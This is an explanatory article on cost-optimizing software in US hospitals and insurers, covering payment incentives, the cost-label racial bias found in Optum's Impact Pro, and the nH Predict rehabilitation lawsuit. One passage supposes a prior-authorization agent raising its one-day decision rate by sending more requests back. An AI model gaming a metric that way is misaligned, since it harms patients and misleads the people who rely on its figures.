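# Cost-optimizing agents in hospital operations and how to bound their objectives

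## What do cost-cutting systems in hospitals decide, and what is an objective?

Hospitals, and the insurers that pay them, use software to rank patients, fill beds, plan discharges and check bills, much of it designed to save money or time. Most documented cases come from the United States, and many involve Medicare, the federal insurance program for people 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In 2025, 55% of those eligible were in Medicare Advantage, private insurance plans that the government pays to cover Medicare patients, according to *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment. Insurers have adopted artificial intelligence quickly. In a 2024 survey of large health insurers, cited in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), 37% used it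 for prior authorization, the approval a doctor must obtain from a payer before giving care, and 44% used it to rule on claims.

A 74-year-old woman with heart failure phones a cardiology clinic, and scheduling software offers her an appointment. The software may double-book her with another patient because a model predicts that one of them will not turn up. Before the appointment, she wakes up unable to breathe and goes to the emergency department, where a triage tool may place her ahead of or behind other patients. If the doctors keep her, bed-management software may choose her ward. Somebody must also decide whether she is an inpatient or "under observation", a billing category for patients whom the hospital watches in a bed without formally admitting them. From the second day, a model may estimate when she can go home.

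Meanwhile, staff at the hospital and at the insurer each carry out utilization review, the check of whether her care is medically necessary and whether the insurer will pay for it. The hospital reviews her chart to secure payment, and the insurer reviews it to determine whether it owes any. She may need a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a form of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay), and her plan may require approval first. Months later, a risk score, a number a model gives each patient so that staff can rank them, may determine whether a nurse phones her every week about her weight and her pills. One widely used risk score ranked patients by cost instead of illness.

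People made all these decisions before there was software for them, and often still do. But a program applies the same rule to every patient, so a slight bias in the rule, such as one toward shorter stays, affects them all.

### Who keeps the saving

Suppose the hospital sends her home on the fourth day instead of the fifth. Who is better off depends on how the payer pays.

Under fee-for-service, the payer pays separately for each service or item. Avoiding a scan saves the payer money but reduces the hospital's revenue, so the hospital has little reason to buy software that avoids scans. MedPAC's *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026) describes this payment method as rewarding providers for giving more care than might be necessary.

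When a hospital receives a fixed payment per admission, it keeps what it saves by shortening a stay. Traditional Medicare pays about 3,150 hospitals this way for inpatient stays. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025) gives the base rates for fiscal year 2026 as $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, which Medicare then adjusts for local wages and for the patient's diagnosis and treatment. The Institute of Medicine's *Rewarding Provider Performance* (2007) lists ways a hospital can keep its costs below the payment: dropping unnecessary services, treating each case less intensively, bargaining harder with suppliers, shortening stays, or taking more of the easy cases within a payment group. Only some of these are good for patients, but the basic payment is the same whichever the hospital chooses.

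The problem of bounding a cost objective is decades older than the software, and Medicare has added rules to limit the incentives its flat payment creates. For certain diagnoses, if a patient moves to post-acute care at least a day sooner than the average for her group, Medicare pays the hospital a daily rate, doubled for the first day, instead of the full amount. If the average stay is five days and the daily rate is a fifth of the full payment, the hospital receives four-fifths of that payment for a patient who leaves for a nursing facility after three days. Hospitals with too many readmissions for any of six conditions, including heart failure, can lose up to 3% of their base operating payments. When a stay becomes extraordinarily expensive, Medicare generally covers 80% of the cost above a threshold, which removes some of the pressure to cut spending on the sickest patients.

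Capitation, a fixed payment per member, shifts the gain from lower spending to the insurer. MedPAC (2026) expects Medicare to pay Medicare Advantage plans an average of $16,242 per member in 2026, and a plan keeps whatever it does not spend on a member's care. The plan therefore has a reason to prevent her next hospital admission, but also to refuse to cover a nursing facility stay. According to AcademyHealth, a health research organization, people worry about too little care when a payment covers a whole episode of care or more, and about waste when it covers less.

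An identity in Beauvais, Ramamonjiarivelo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Eight Basic Payment Methods in Health Care*, helps to show where a saving can come from:

spending = people covered × share who receive care × services per patient × cost per service × markup

A hospital paid a flat sum per admission gains when services per patient or the cost of each service falls. A health plan paid a flat sum per member gains when any of the last four terms falls. Cheaper gloves lower the cost per service, and refusing a rehabilitation stay lowers the services per patient, but both appear only as lower spending in a ledger of total spending.

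Real contracts mix these payment methods. Medicare Advantage plans receive a fixed amount per member but often pay hospitals and doctors fee-for-service. About a quarter of Medicare members with full benefits are in arrangements where providers typically bill for each service and later receive a bonus or pay a penalty based on a spending target. Beauvais and colleagues therefore separate the unit of payment (what the bill is for) from the unit of accountability (who bears the financial risk). A hospital that runs the same discharge program for every patient may gain or lose money by shortening a stay, depending on how that patient's care is paid for.

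### One chart, two reviewers

The choice between inpatient and observation status shows the conflict, because insurers usually pay hospitals more for an inpatient stay. R1, a hospital billing company, launched a utilization review product in September 2026, and the Guthrie Clinic, a non-profit health system in Pennsylvania and New York, was among the first to install it. According to *R1 Unveils Phare Utilization Management on Phare OS* (Pennic, 2026), the software reviews every case from admission to discharge, compares it with the insurer's contract terms and past denials, and moves the cases with the most at stake up the reviewers' list. Nurses and physician advisors still make the decision.

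According to the vendor, the product flagged about 65% of observation stays at one early customer as meeting the threshold for inpatient billing. The hospital may have been underbilling for years, or the software may set the threshold at a level that favors R1's customers. An insurer's tool could well produce a much lower figure from the same charts.

The hospital and the plan also have different incentives to avoid delay. Suppose the woman with heart failure is fit to leave but needs the nursing facility, and her plan has paid the hospital a flat sum. Each day the plan takes to approve the facility, she stays in a hospital she no longer needs. The hospital can't give her bed to another patient, while the plan pays nothing extra.

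Insurers also save money when nobody contests a denial. Mello and colleagues note that patients and providers appeal only a small fraction of denials, and cite a study of Medicare Advantage plans in which nearly 82% of appealed denials were overturned. The appealed cases are probably the stronger ones, so the error rate for all denials is probably lower. But 82% is still very high for a process meant to separate necessary care from unnecessary care.

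Providers and insurers now both use automation. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) describes an "automation arms race" in which each side profits while total costs rise. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, are one example. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports a study that linked them to extra billable work worth $3,044 per physician a year, and some insurers have responded by cutting payments or challenging the billing codes. The increase could come from fuller notes or inflated ones.

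### Objectives, and the things that stand in for them

An objective is the quantity that people build, train, instruct or pay a system to increase or reduce. For a discharge-planning program, the objective might be the average length of stay in days.

Length of stay is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the real goal. That goal is for patients to recover without occupying beds longer than they need to. A hospital can lower its average stay by getting test results back sooner or by sending people home too ill.

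A label is the outcome that developers train a model to predict. A readmission model might have the label "returned to this hospital within 30 days". With that label, a patient who goes to a different hospital or dies at home counts as a success in the training data.

A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted decision must meet, however much the hospital could save by breaking it. An example is "No discharge while the patient's oxygen level is below the limit her doctor set." The system can pursue its objective freely among the decisions that meet the constraint.

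Constraints matter because of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. When people make a measure into a target, it stops being a good guide to what it once tracked. This happens because there are usually easier ways to move the measure than improving the thing itself. A hospital under pressure to reduce readmissions can look after people better at home, or it can put returning patients under observation, which does not count as an admission.

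### Scores, optimizers and agents

A score gives a doctor advice, such as a 70% chance that a patient will be ready to leave tomorrow, which the doctor may use or ignore. An optimizer picks a plan. It takes the scores of 300 patients together with the free beds, nurses and ambulances, and searches for the arrangement with the fewest bed-days or the lowest cost, so each patient's discharge also depends on the other patients' conditions. An agent is software that plans and takes several steps toward a goal without approval of each step. It might carry out the optimizer's plan by booking the ambulance, messaging the pharmacy and filing the request with the insurer.

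If the objective is bad, a doctor can reject the advice a scoring tool gives, but an agent may bring an ambulance to the door before anyone has looked at the chart. Becker's Hospital Review's *What agentic AI actually means for healthcare operations* (2026) describes agents as software that reasons, acts across systems and handles exceptions. The exceptions matter because a clerk stopping over an odd case is one way a hospital finds out that a rule is wrong.

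A system's objective may be set outside the program's code. It can come from the training labels. Mello and colleagues warn that a tool for predicting appeals may learn from an insurer's past behavior and so treat old denials as correct. The objective can also come from a formula, like R1's ranking of cases by financial risk, or from the prompt, the written instructions that a language model works from. One line in the prompt about keeping stays below the regional average would be enough. A manager can add an objective to a neutral forecast of length of stay by marking staff down whenever they exceed it. The vendor's contract can also set the objective. WISeR, the Medicare trial of AI-assisted preapproval that Tahir (2026) covered in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, pays the reviewing companies out of savings.

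### The case for cutting costs

Savings often help patients. A patient who stays in hospital two days longer than necessary has two more days at risk of a fall or a catheter infection, and someone else may spend those days on a gurney in the emergency department waiting for the bed. An unnecessary operation can lead to a wound infection. Patients also pay for waste directly. MedPAC points out that fee-for-service can push their share of the bill higher than necessary, and that people in traditional Medicare without other coverage have no cap on what they may owe.

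Evidence also suggests that payers can cut a good deal of care without most members noticing. MedPAC estimates that Medicare Advantage plans spend 15% to 18% less on medical services than fee-for-service Medicare would have spent, while members of both report broadly similar access and satisfaction. This is a serious point in favor of managing costs, but a survey average would barely change if a few people in every thousand lost a rehabilitation stay they needed. Taxpayers have not saved money, because Medicare pays the plans more than it would have spent on the same members under fee-for-service.

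The OECD, drawing on reviews of how countries pay doctors, associates capitation with less use of services and somewhat lower costs, but also with shorter consultations. Prior authorization can limit unnecessary services, according to the *MedPAC June 2026 Report to Congress Detailed Summary* (2026), but excessive or poorly targeted use may delay or block care that patients need.

### What the deployments of 2026 automate

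*Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* (Parduhn, December 4, 2026) reported that Humana, a large Medicare Advantage insurer, and Ochsner Health, a Louisiana hospital system, were piloting AI inside Ochsner's medical record and prior authorization workflow. The AI "largely" automates the request for approval, and Humana is already talking to other hospital systems about it. Automating the request does not settle how the insurer decides whether to approve it.

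In 2021, Epic and Humana named Ochsner as an early site for electronic prior authorization inside Epic, the record system that many US hospitals use. Ochsner was also among the first to get a newer Epic tool that, according to Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026), immediately shows doctors whether a procedure needs an insurer's approval.

A prior authorization request involves several steps. In August, *R1 drills down on AI prior authorizations with Humata buy* (Hughes, 2026) reported R1's purchase of Humata, which sells hospitals software that checks whether the insurer requires approval, retrieves its policy, assembles the clinical records, submits the request, tracks its status and keeps monitoring after approval. OpenAI is testing a more general method with the insurer Cigna, CVS Health and others. Its agents operate record systems and insurers' websites through the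 screen, as a clerk would. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) lists referrals and prior authorizations among their tasks.

For insurers, Optum's software extracts facts from a patient's records and compares them with clinical criteria. At most of the insurers now starting to use it, a human reviewer makes the decision, and an Optum physician told Becker's Payer Issues that the company will not automate denials (*Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers*). Humana's arrangement with athenahealth, which sells record software to medical practices, goes further in removing staff from the process. It covers more than 180,000 clinicians and resolves over 70% of requests "touch-free", according to Pennic (2026) in *Humana and athenahealth Expand Nationwide FHIR-Based Electronic Prior Authorization Across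 180,000 Clinicians*, though resolved requests are not necessarily approved.

Humana also aims in 2026 to decide at least 95% of complete electronic requests within one business day. If requests sent back to the hospital for missing documents aren't counted, an agent with this percentage as its objective could raise it by sending more requests back. Counting every request from when it first arrives, complete or not, would prevent this.

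## How did a care-management score rank patients by cost instead of illness?

High-risk care-management programs give people with complex illnesses such as heart failure extra primary care appointments, help coordinating their treatment, and a dedicated nurse who may phone them every week. The programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to choose who gets a place. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

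By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers did not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, the health services arm of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Outsiders can rarely study a commercial algorithm closely, but the researchers had this one's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later medical records, so they could trace the disparity to a cause.

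### Equal scores, unequal illness

The records covered primary care patients in risk-based contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Under these contracts, the provider bears some of the financial risk of the patients' care. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Many appeared in more than one year, so the data included 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. All were insured, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare.

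The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for enrollment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors information from the patients' records and asked whether the patients would benefit from the program.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Test results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anemia and higher cholesterol than White patients.

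The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many places Black patients had lost this way. They replaced a healthier White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, so their 17.7% of the places was already more than a proportional share. A hospital that checked only the shares would have seen nothing wrong. Comparing how ill patients of each race are at equal scores reveals the problem, and a regulator could also make that comparison. The 46.5% is a benchmark that is probably out of reach in practice, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, which a real model would have to predict in advance.

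### Right about cost, wrong about need

The model was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Statisticians call a score calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. Write R for the score, C for next year's cost, H for the number of chronic conditions, and E[C | R, Black] for the average cost of Black patients with score R. The study then found:

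E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

Both results can be true because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower spending on inpatient surgery and specialists but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

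Some of a patient's illness leads to appointments, tests and operations, the insurer pays for them, and the model learns to predict the payments. Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients, so the ranking would place them too low even if the insurer paid for all the care they received and the model predicted those payments perfectly.

Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and mistrust of doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Their own study does not measure how much each of these factors contributed to the gap.

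In this hypothetical example, a perfect cost forecast produces a bad ranking. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each and are equally ill. Each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in group A but $1,500 in group B, whose members find it harder to see a doctor. The model predicts every patient's cost to the dollar. The program has 120 places.

| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Predicted cost, group A | Predicted cost, group B |
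|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 20 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Five | 30 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| Four | 50 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Three or fewer | 900 | $6,000 or less | $4,500 or less |

Ranking by cost gives 100 places to group A, enough for everyone in it with at least four conditions, and 20 to group B. Fifty people in group A with four conditions get places ahead of 30 people in group B with five. Ranking by illness would give places to all 100 people with five or six conditions and split the last 20 among those with four, so each group would get about 60.

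More data or a better model would not help, because the forecasts have no errors left to remove. The usual checks would not catch the problem either. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity test would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

### Why deleting race does not help

Impact Pro did not use race as an input, but it used the previous year's diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, which reflect who received care. In the example, a model that uses last year's bills but not group membership predicts $7,500 for a woman in group B with five conditions, because that is what her care cost last year.

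Hiding each patient's group from the model would even out the ranking if the only input were a complete count of each patient's conditions, since two people with five conditions would get the same score. But claims data also include spending, and they contain fewer diagnoses for people who rarely see a doctor.

Race was useful for checking the score, however. The researchers could find the gap only because the hospital had recorded how patients described themselves.

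### Changing the label

Developers had ordinary reasons for predicting cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that cost summarizes a person's health needs efficiently, is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it graded them on how well they predicted cost. Care-management programs also exist partly to save money, so looking for expensive patients seems sensible.

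Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it tends to raise spending on primary care and help at home. Even a payer that cares only about savings should therefore predict avoidable costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models, none of which used race as an input, that differed only in the label they predicted. They trained the models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

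| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, while every model remained reasonably good at finding all three outcomes. The model trained on avoidable cost found more preventable spending and selected more Black patients than the one trained on total cost. Even the model trained on chronic conditions captured only half a percentage point less of the avoidable cost than the total-cost model did, so a hospital trying to save money had little to gain from the biased total-cost label.

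The researchers took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This experiment used past data, and the improvements were to follow in a later version of the product, so the 84% does not measure how many more patients got a nurse.

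Optum still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). The company said that hospitals should use the cost model alongside other information, above all the doctor's expertise. But at the hospital in the study, doctors' judgment corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

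### What the patients lost

The study shows that the score directed places toward healthier people, but does not measure deaths or complications among the patients who missed out. Its two mortality figures, 7.6% and 30%, are estimated differences in death rates. The researchers used other studies to derive them from the gaps in blood pressure and blood sugar between Black and White patients with equal scores. The figures describe how much sicker the Black patients were, not how many patients died because of the score.

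Such an estimate would require knowing how much the program helps, and trials of care management have had mixed results. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) cites randomized trials in California, Tennessee and Philadelphia that found large reductions in emergency visits and hospital stays. It also cites several that found no such effect, including a well-known trial of the Camden Coalition's program. If the hospital's program helped little, being passed over did little harm to patients' health, though nurses still spent their time on the wrong people.

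### The discharge model in Chicago

The University of Chicago's hospital nearly made a similar mistake with a model for shortening stays. According to The Living Library, the work began at the end of 2017 and used three years of patient data. The hospital wanted to predict which patients could leave earliest, so that a case manager could remove anything that might delay their discharge, freeing beds and getting people home sooner.

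The data scientists started with clinical information, then found that adding patients' zip codes made the predictions more accurate. Patients from poor or predominantly African American neighborhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have sent case managers to a richer, whiter group who needed them less. In UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*, Marshall Chin, a professor of healthcare ethics there, says the analysts were "horrified" when they saw what would have happened. They went to the hospital's diversity and equity committee and became advocates of formal checks on new algorithms.

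Chin also co-wrote *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), which presents the case as a hypothetical. One remedy it discusses is to adjust the cutoffs so that each group gets a proportional share of the case managers, if necessary after accounting for differences in illness.

Zip code, unlike race in the Optum case, was an input, so removing it could have some effect. But the hospital would still be giving help to whoever is likely to leave soonest. A patient who is about to go home has little use for a case manager, while one with nobody to look after her at home may wait days for a case manager to arrange help. If the model were trained to predict how many days a patient stays in the hospital after she is fit to leave, using zip code might well direct more help to poorer neighborhoods.

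### Cost labels since 2019

Within days of the Optum study, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive that the results were unlawful, "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth had welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", which was accurate but did not address the criticism that the score ranked patients by cost instead of illness.

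Others defended such tools. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, told Fierce Healthcare that abandoning them would mean losing what was useful along with what was flawed, and asked whether the fault lay with the tool or with how the hospital used it. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told Nature that people should compare algorithms with human decisions before concluding that they make things worse. In his team's unpublished comparisons from public health, criminal justice and education, the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people. This is a good argument against going back to choosing patients by hand, but it doesn't justify keeping the cost label, since the hospital could have used the same software with a better label.

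Impact Pro was probably not unusual. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2020) summarized an investigation by the news site STAT, which found similar problems with several algorithms in hospitals across the country. By contrast, the actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested two of its own Medicare models using the Optum study's definition of bias and reported no sign of it. Both models worked from diagnoses, which may be why they did better. However, Milliman tested them on Medicare claims, which do not show undiagnosed illnesses.

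Cost labels are still used. Sheth and colleagues write that care-management programs in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, typically select 3% to 5% of members using scores that predict future cost or future hospital and emergency use. They object that expensive patients are not necessarily easy to help. A comatose patient on a ventilator will cost a great deal, but an outreach worker can do little for him. A patient who has just started insulin may need only modest help to avoid a crisis.

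Researchers tested a different objective, ranking patients by how much the program would reduce their expected emergency visits and hospital stays. The study followed 9,266 high-risk adults in Washington State. Clinics that switched to the new ranking had 92 fewer such visits per 1,000 member-months than the 188 expected. Black, Hispanic and White patients all benefited. Only about 20% of patients in the top third of one ranking were also in the top third of the other.

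There are reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The clinics were not assigned at random, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that runs the program. The estimates also seem inconsistent. Staff engaged about 31% of the patients, and those patients had an estimated 208 fewer visits. That would lower the overall rate by about 64, not the reported 92, so something other than the ranking may have differed between the clinics.

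UC Davis Health in California uses a model that predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes how the hospital's staff compared predicted with actual visits by race, gender and neighborhood. The model had underestimated the risk for African American and Hispanic patients, and the hospital adjusted it, according to This Week Health's *UC Davis Health Unveils AI Model to Improve Care and Equity*. This comparison can detect inaccurate predictions, but not whether the model is predicting the wrong outcome. Impact Pro would have passed the equivalent test for cost. Similarly, if the UC Davis model rates a patient as low risk and that patient needs the hospital but never goes, the prediction counts as correct.

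Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, developed a way to test the label itself. It uses a small sample to estimate how much data a model would need to learn the pattern in each group of patients. If the estimates for Black and White patients with the same label differ widely, the label probably means something different for each group. They tested the method on claims data with the same three labels as Obermeyer and colleagues, and needed only 1,024 patients. Among high-risk patients, the estimates for Black and White patients differed clearly with both cost labels. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not distinguishable from zero.

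Diagnoses can also mislead, because a patient has to see a doctor to get one. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared models for choosing whom to test for undiagnosed disease, some trained on recorded diagnoses and others on laboratory measurements. For diabetes, the two models each selected 10% of all participants for testing, but the one trained on measurements found 89% of the non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes, while the one trained on diagnoses found 32%. The measurement model selected 74% of the non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, compared with 26% for the diagnosis model, and in both cases only about 3% of those tested had the disease. It still found as large a share of the white participants with undiagnosed diabetes as the diagnosis model did.

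## What happened when a prediction set how long rehabilitation would be paid for?

Patients who leave the hospital too weak to manage at home often spend a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, where they get nursing and physical therapy. A Medicare Advantage plan pays only while it considers this care medically necessary, so someone working for the plan has to decide when to stop paying. Staff at UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days each patient would stay. The central allegation is that employees had to make patients' stays match those estimates.

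The program belongs to naviHealth, which manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage plans. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought it the next year for $2.5 billion. Skilled nursing stays cost traditional Medicare an average of $16,000 each in 2023, according to MedPAC figures cited in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

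### What nH Predict produces

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and families suing UnitedHealth allege that the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. In the same paragraph, they allege that the program's output determines when payment stops. The company denies the whole paragraph.

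According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates each patient's length of stay, likely physical improvement, intensity of therapy, need for help afterwards and risk of returning to the hospital. It also estimates where similar patients went next. Staff can use these estimates to plan ahead. For example, if a patient will probably leave around day 17, they can order a walker and arrange home care well before then.

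naviHealth's care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, also use the prediction to help decide when to review a patient's case. On the review date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators can approve care but can't deny it. According to UnitedHealth Group, only the medical directors deny care, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. A company spokesperson gave Healthcare Dive the same answer when the lawsuit began.

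Even if this is entirely accurate, the prediction can influence when coverage ends. A patient reviewed on day 14 can lose coverage a week earlier than an identical patient reviewed on day 21. The coordinator also decides which cases the physician sees. If her managers judge her by how closely stays match the predictions, she has a reason to refer a borderline case instead of approving it, and the physician may then deny it in good faith.

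### How a target turns a forecast into an objective

Healthcare Finance News reports that a STAT investigation found UnitedHealth had set employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict gave. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, attributes the goal to naviHealth's internal documents and dates it to 2023. The plaintiffs also allege that the company disciplined and fired people who deviated. UnitedHealth denies both allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

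If the goal existed, it changed what the prediction was for. The error of a forecast is:

error = |actual stay − predicted stay|

The model's developers can reduce this error only by improving the predicted stay, but a coordinator can't change the prediction, so she can reduce the error only by changing the actual stay. The formula that measures accuracy for the developers serves as her objective, and it doesn't include whether the patient can walk.

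One percent is also a very narrow margin. For a predicted stay of 17 days it is about four hours, so the goal probably applied to averages over many patients. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, for a total of 340 days. She can exceed that total by 3.4 days. If one patient develops a wound infection and needs 27 days, she has to cut 6.6 days from the other 19 patients' stays, unless some of them recover early, even though their condition has not changed.

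Even unbiased predictions would not solve this. If individual stays typically differ from the prediction by eight days, the average for 20 patients will typically be off by about 1.8 days, or 10%. A coordinator would need more than 2,000 patients for the typical error from chance to fall to 1%. Anyone who regularly met the goal with a normal caseload would probably be adjusting the stays.

Such a target also makes the model look more accurate than it is, because many patients leave near the predicted day when their coverage ends around then. If developers later train the model on records of those stays, it will learn to predict the shortened stays as though they were the time patients needed.

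### The patients who sued

Gene Lokken, the first plaintiff named in the Minnesota case, was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and fractured his leg and ankle. He spent about a month in a nursing facility without physical activity while the bones healed, then began therapy. UnitedHealthcare paid from July 1 to July 20, then stopped, saying more days were not medically necessary. His family appealed and lost. According to the complaint, they paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023, roughly $150,000 in total.

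Potter writes that an algorithm determined Lokken was done with rehabilitation. The plaintiffs' account of his care doesn't give the length of stay that nH Predict predicted for him, so it can't show that the prediction determined when payment ended. UnitedHealth admits when it paid for his care and that he appealed, but denies that it failed to review his records.

Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, went to a nursing facility in August 2023 with pins and a metal frame holding her leg still. Her doctor had recommended about three months of care. After two weeks, UnitedHealthcare gave notice that it would stop paying. She appealed to KePRO, one of the independent organizations that review such decisions for Medicare, and KePRO ruled for her on September 27. The plaintiffs say the insurer had sent her a second denial, covering the following period, the day before that ruling. After a further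 notice in October, KePRO ruled against her, though she still could not walk. Statistics on appeals would count her first case as a win for the patient, even though it extended her coverage only briefly.

Darlene Buckner's case was about admission rather than the end of a stay. After her open-heart surgery, UnitedHealthcare refused to approve either a rehabilitation hospital or a skilled nursing facility, and she went home. A hospital case worker appealed, and the insurer approved the nursing facility a day later. By then she needed a new referral from her own doctor, and the facility admitted her on November 21, five days after she left the hospital. The plaintiffs say her condition got worse in the meantime.

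*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) lists ten periods of care that UnitedHealthcare cut short, all after about 19 days or less. The plaintiffs attribute this pattern to nH Predict. But lawyers choose plaintiffs whose stories resemble one another, and a physician applying Medicare's criteria might also end many stays in the second or third week. Telling these explanations apart would require the predicted and actual lengths of stay for many patients, including those whose coverage continued.

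### What remains of the Minnesota case

The plaintiffs sued in federal court in November 2023. They alleged that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, overrode the patients' own doctors, and relied on most people not appealing. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into every contract.

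Both contract claims depend on the document that tells members what their plan covers, in which UnitedHealthcare states that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about care. The court will consider whether the company kept that promise, not whether Lokken needed more therapy or whether the insurer's decision process broke Medicare's rules. In June 2025 the judge confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of these plan documents. The plaintiffs could therefore win without anyone establishing how often nH Predict is wrong, and poor predictions alone would not make UnitedHealth liable.

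The next dispute was over discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over its projections of how much buying naviHealth would save on post-acute care, its internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about post-acute care. The staff records go back to November 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare incentives before and after nH Predict came into use.

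UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the program. This matters less for finding out what the system was optimizing, because a 1% goal would appear in a performance review or a manager's email and might not be in the code at all. But without the data, the plaintiffs can't easily test whether the predictions were too short for particular kinds of patients.

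In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them represent everyone in the same position. It also set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. On September 1, the court moved one of the plaintiffs' earlier deadlines back by a month and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest. The court had not certified a class by September 4, when UnitedHealth filed its latest answer.

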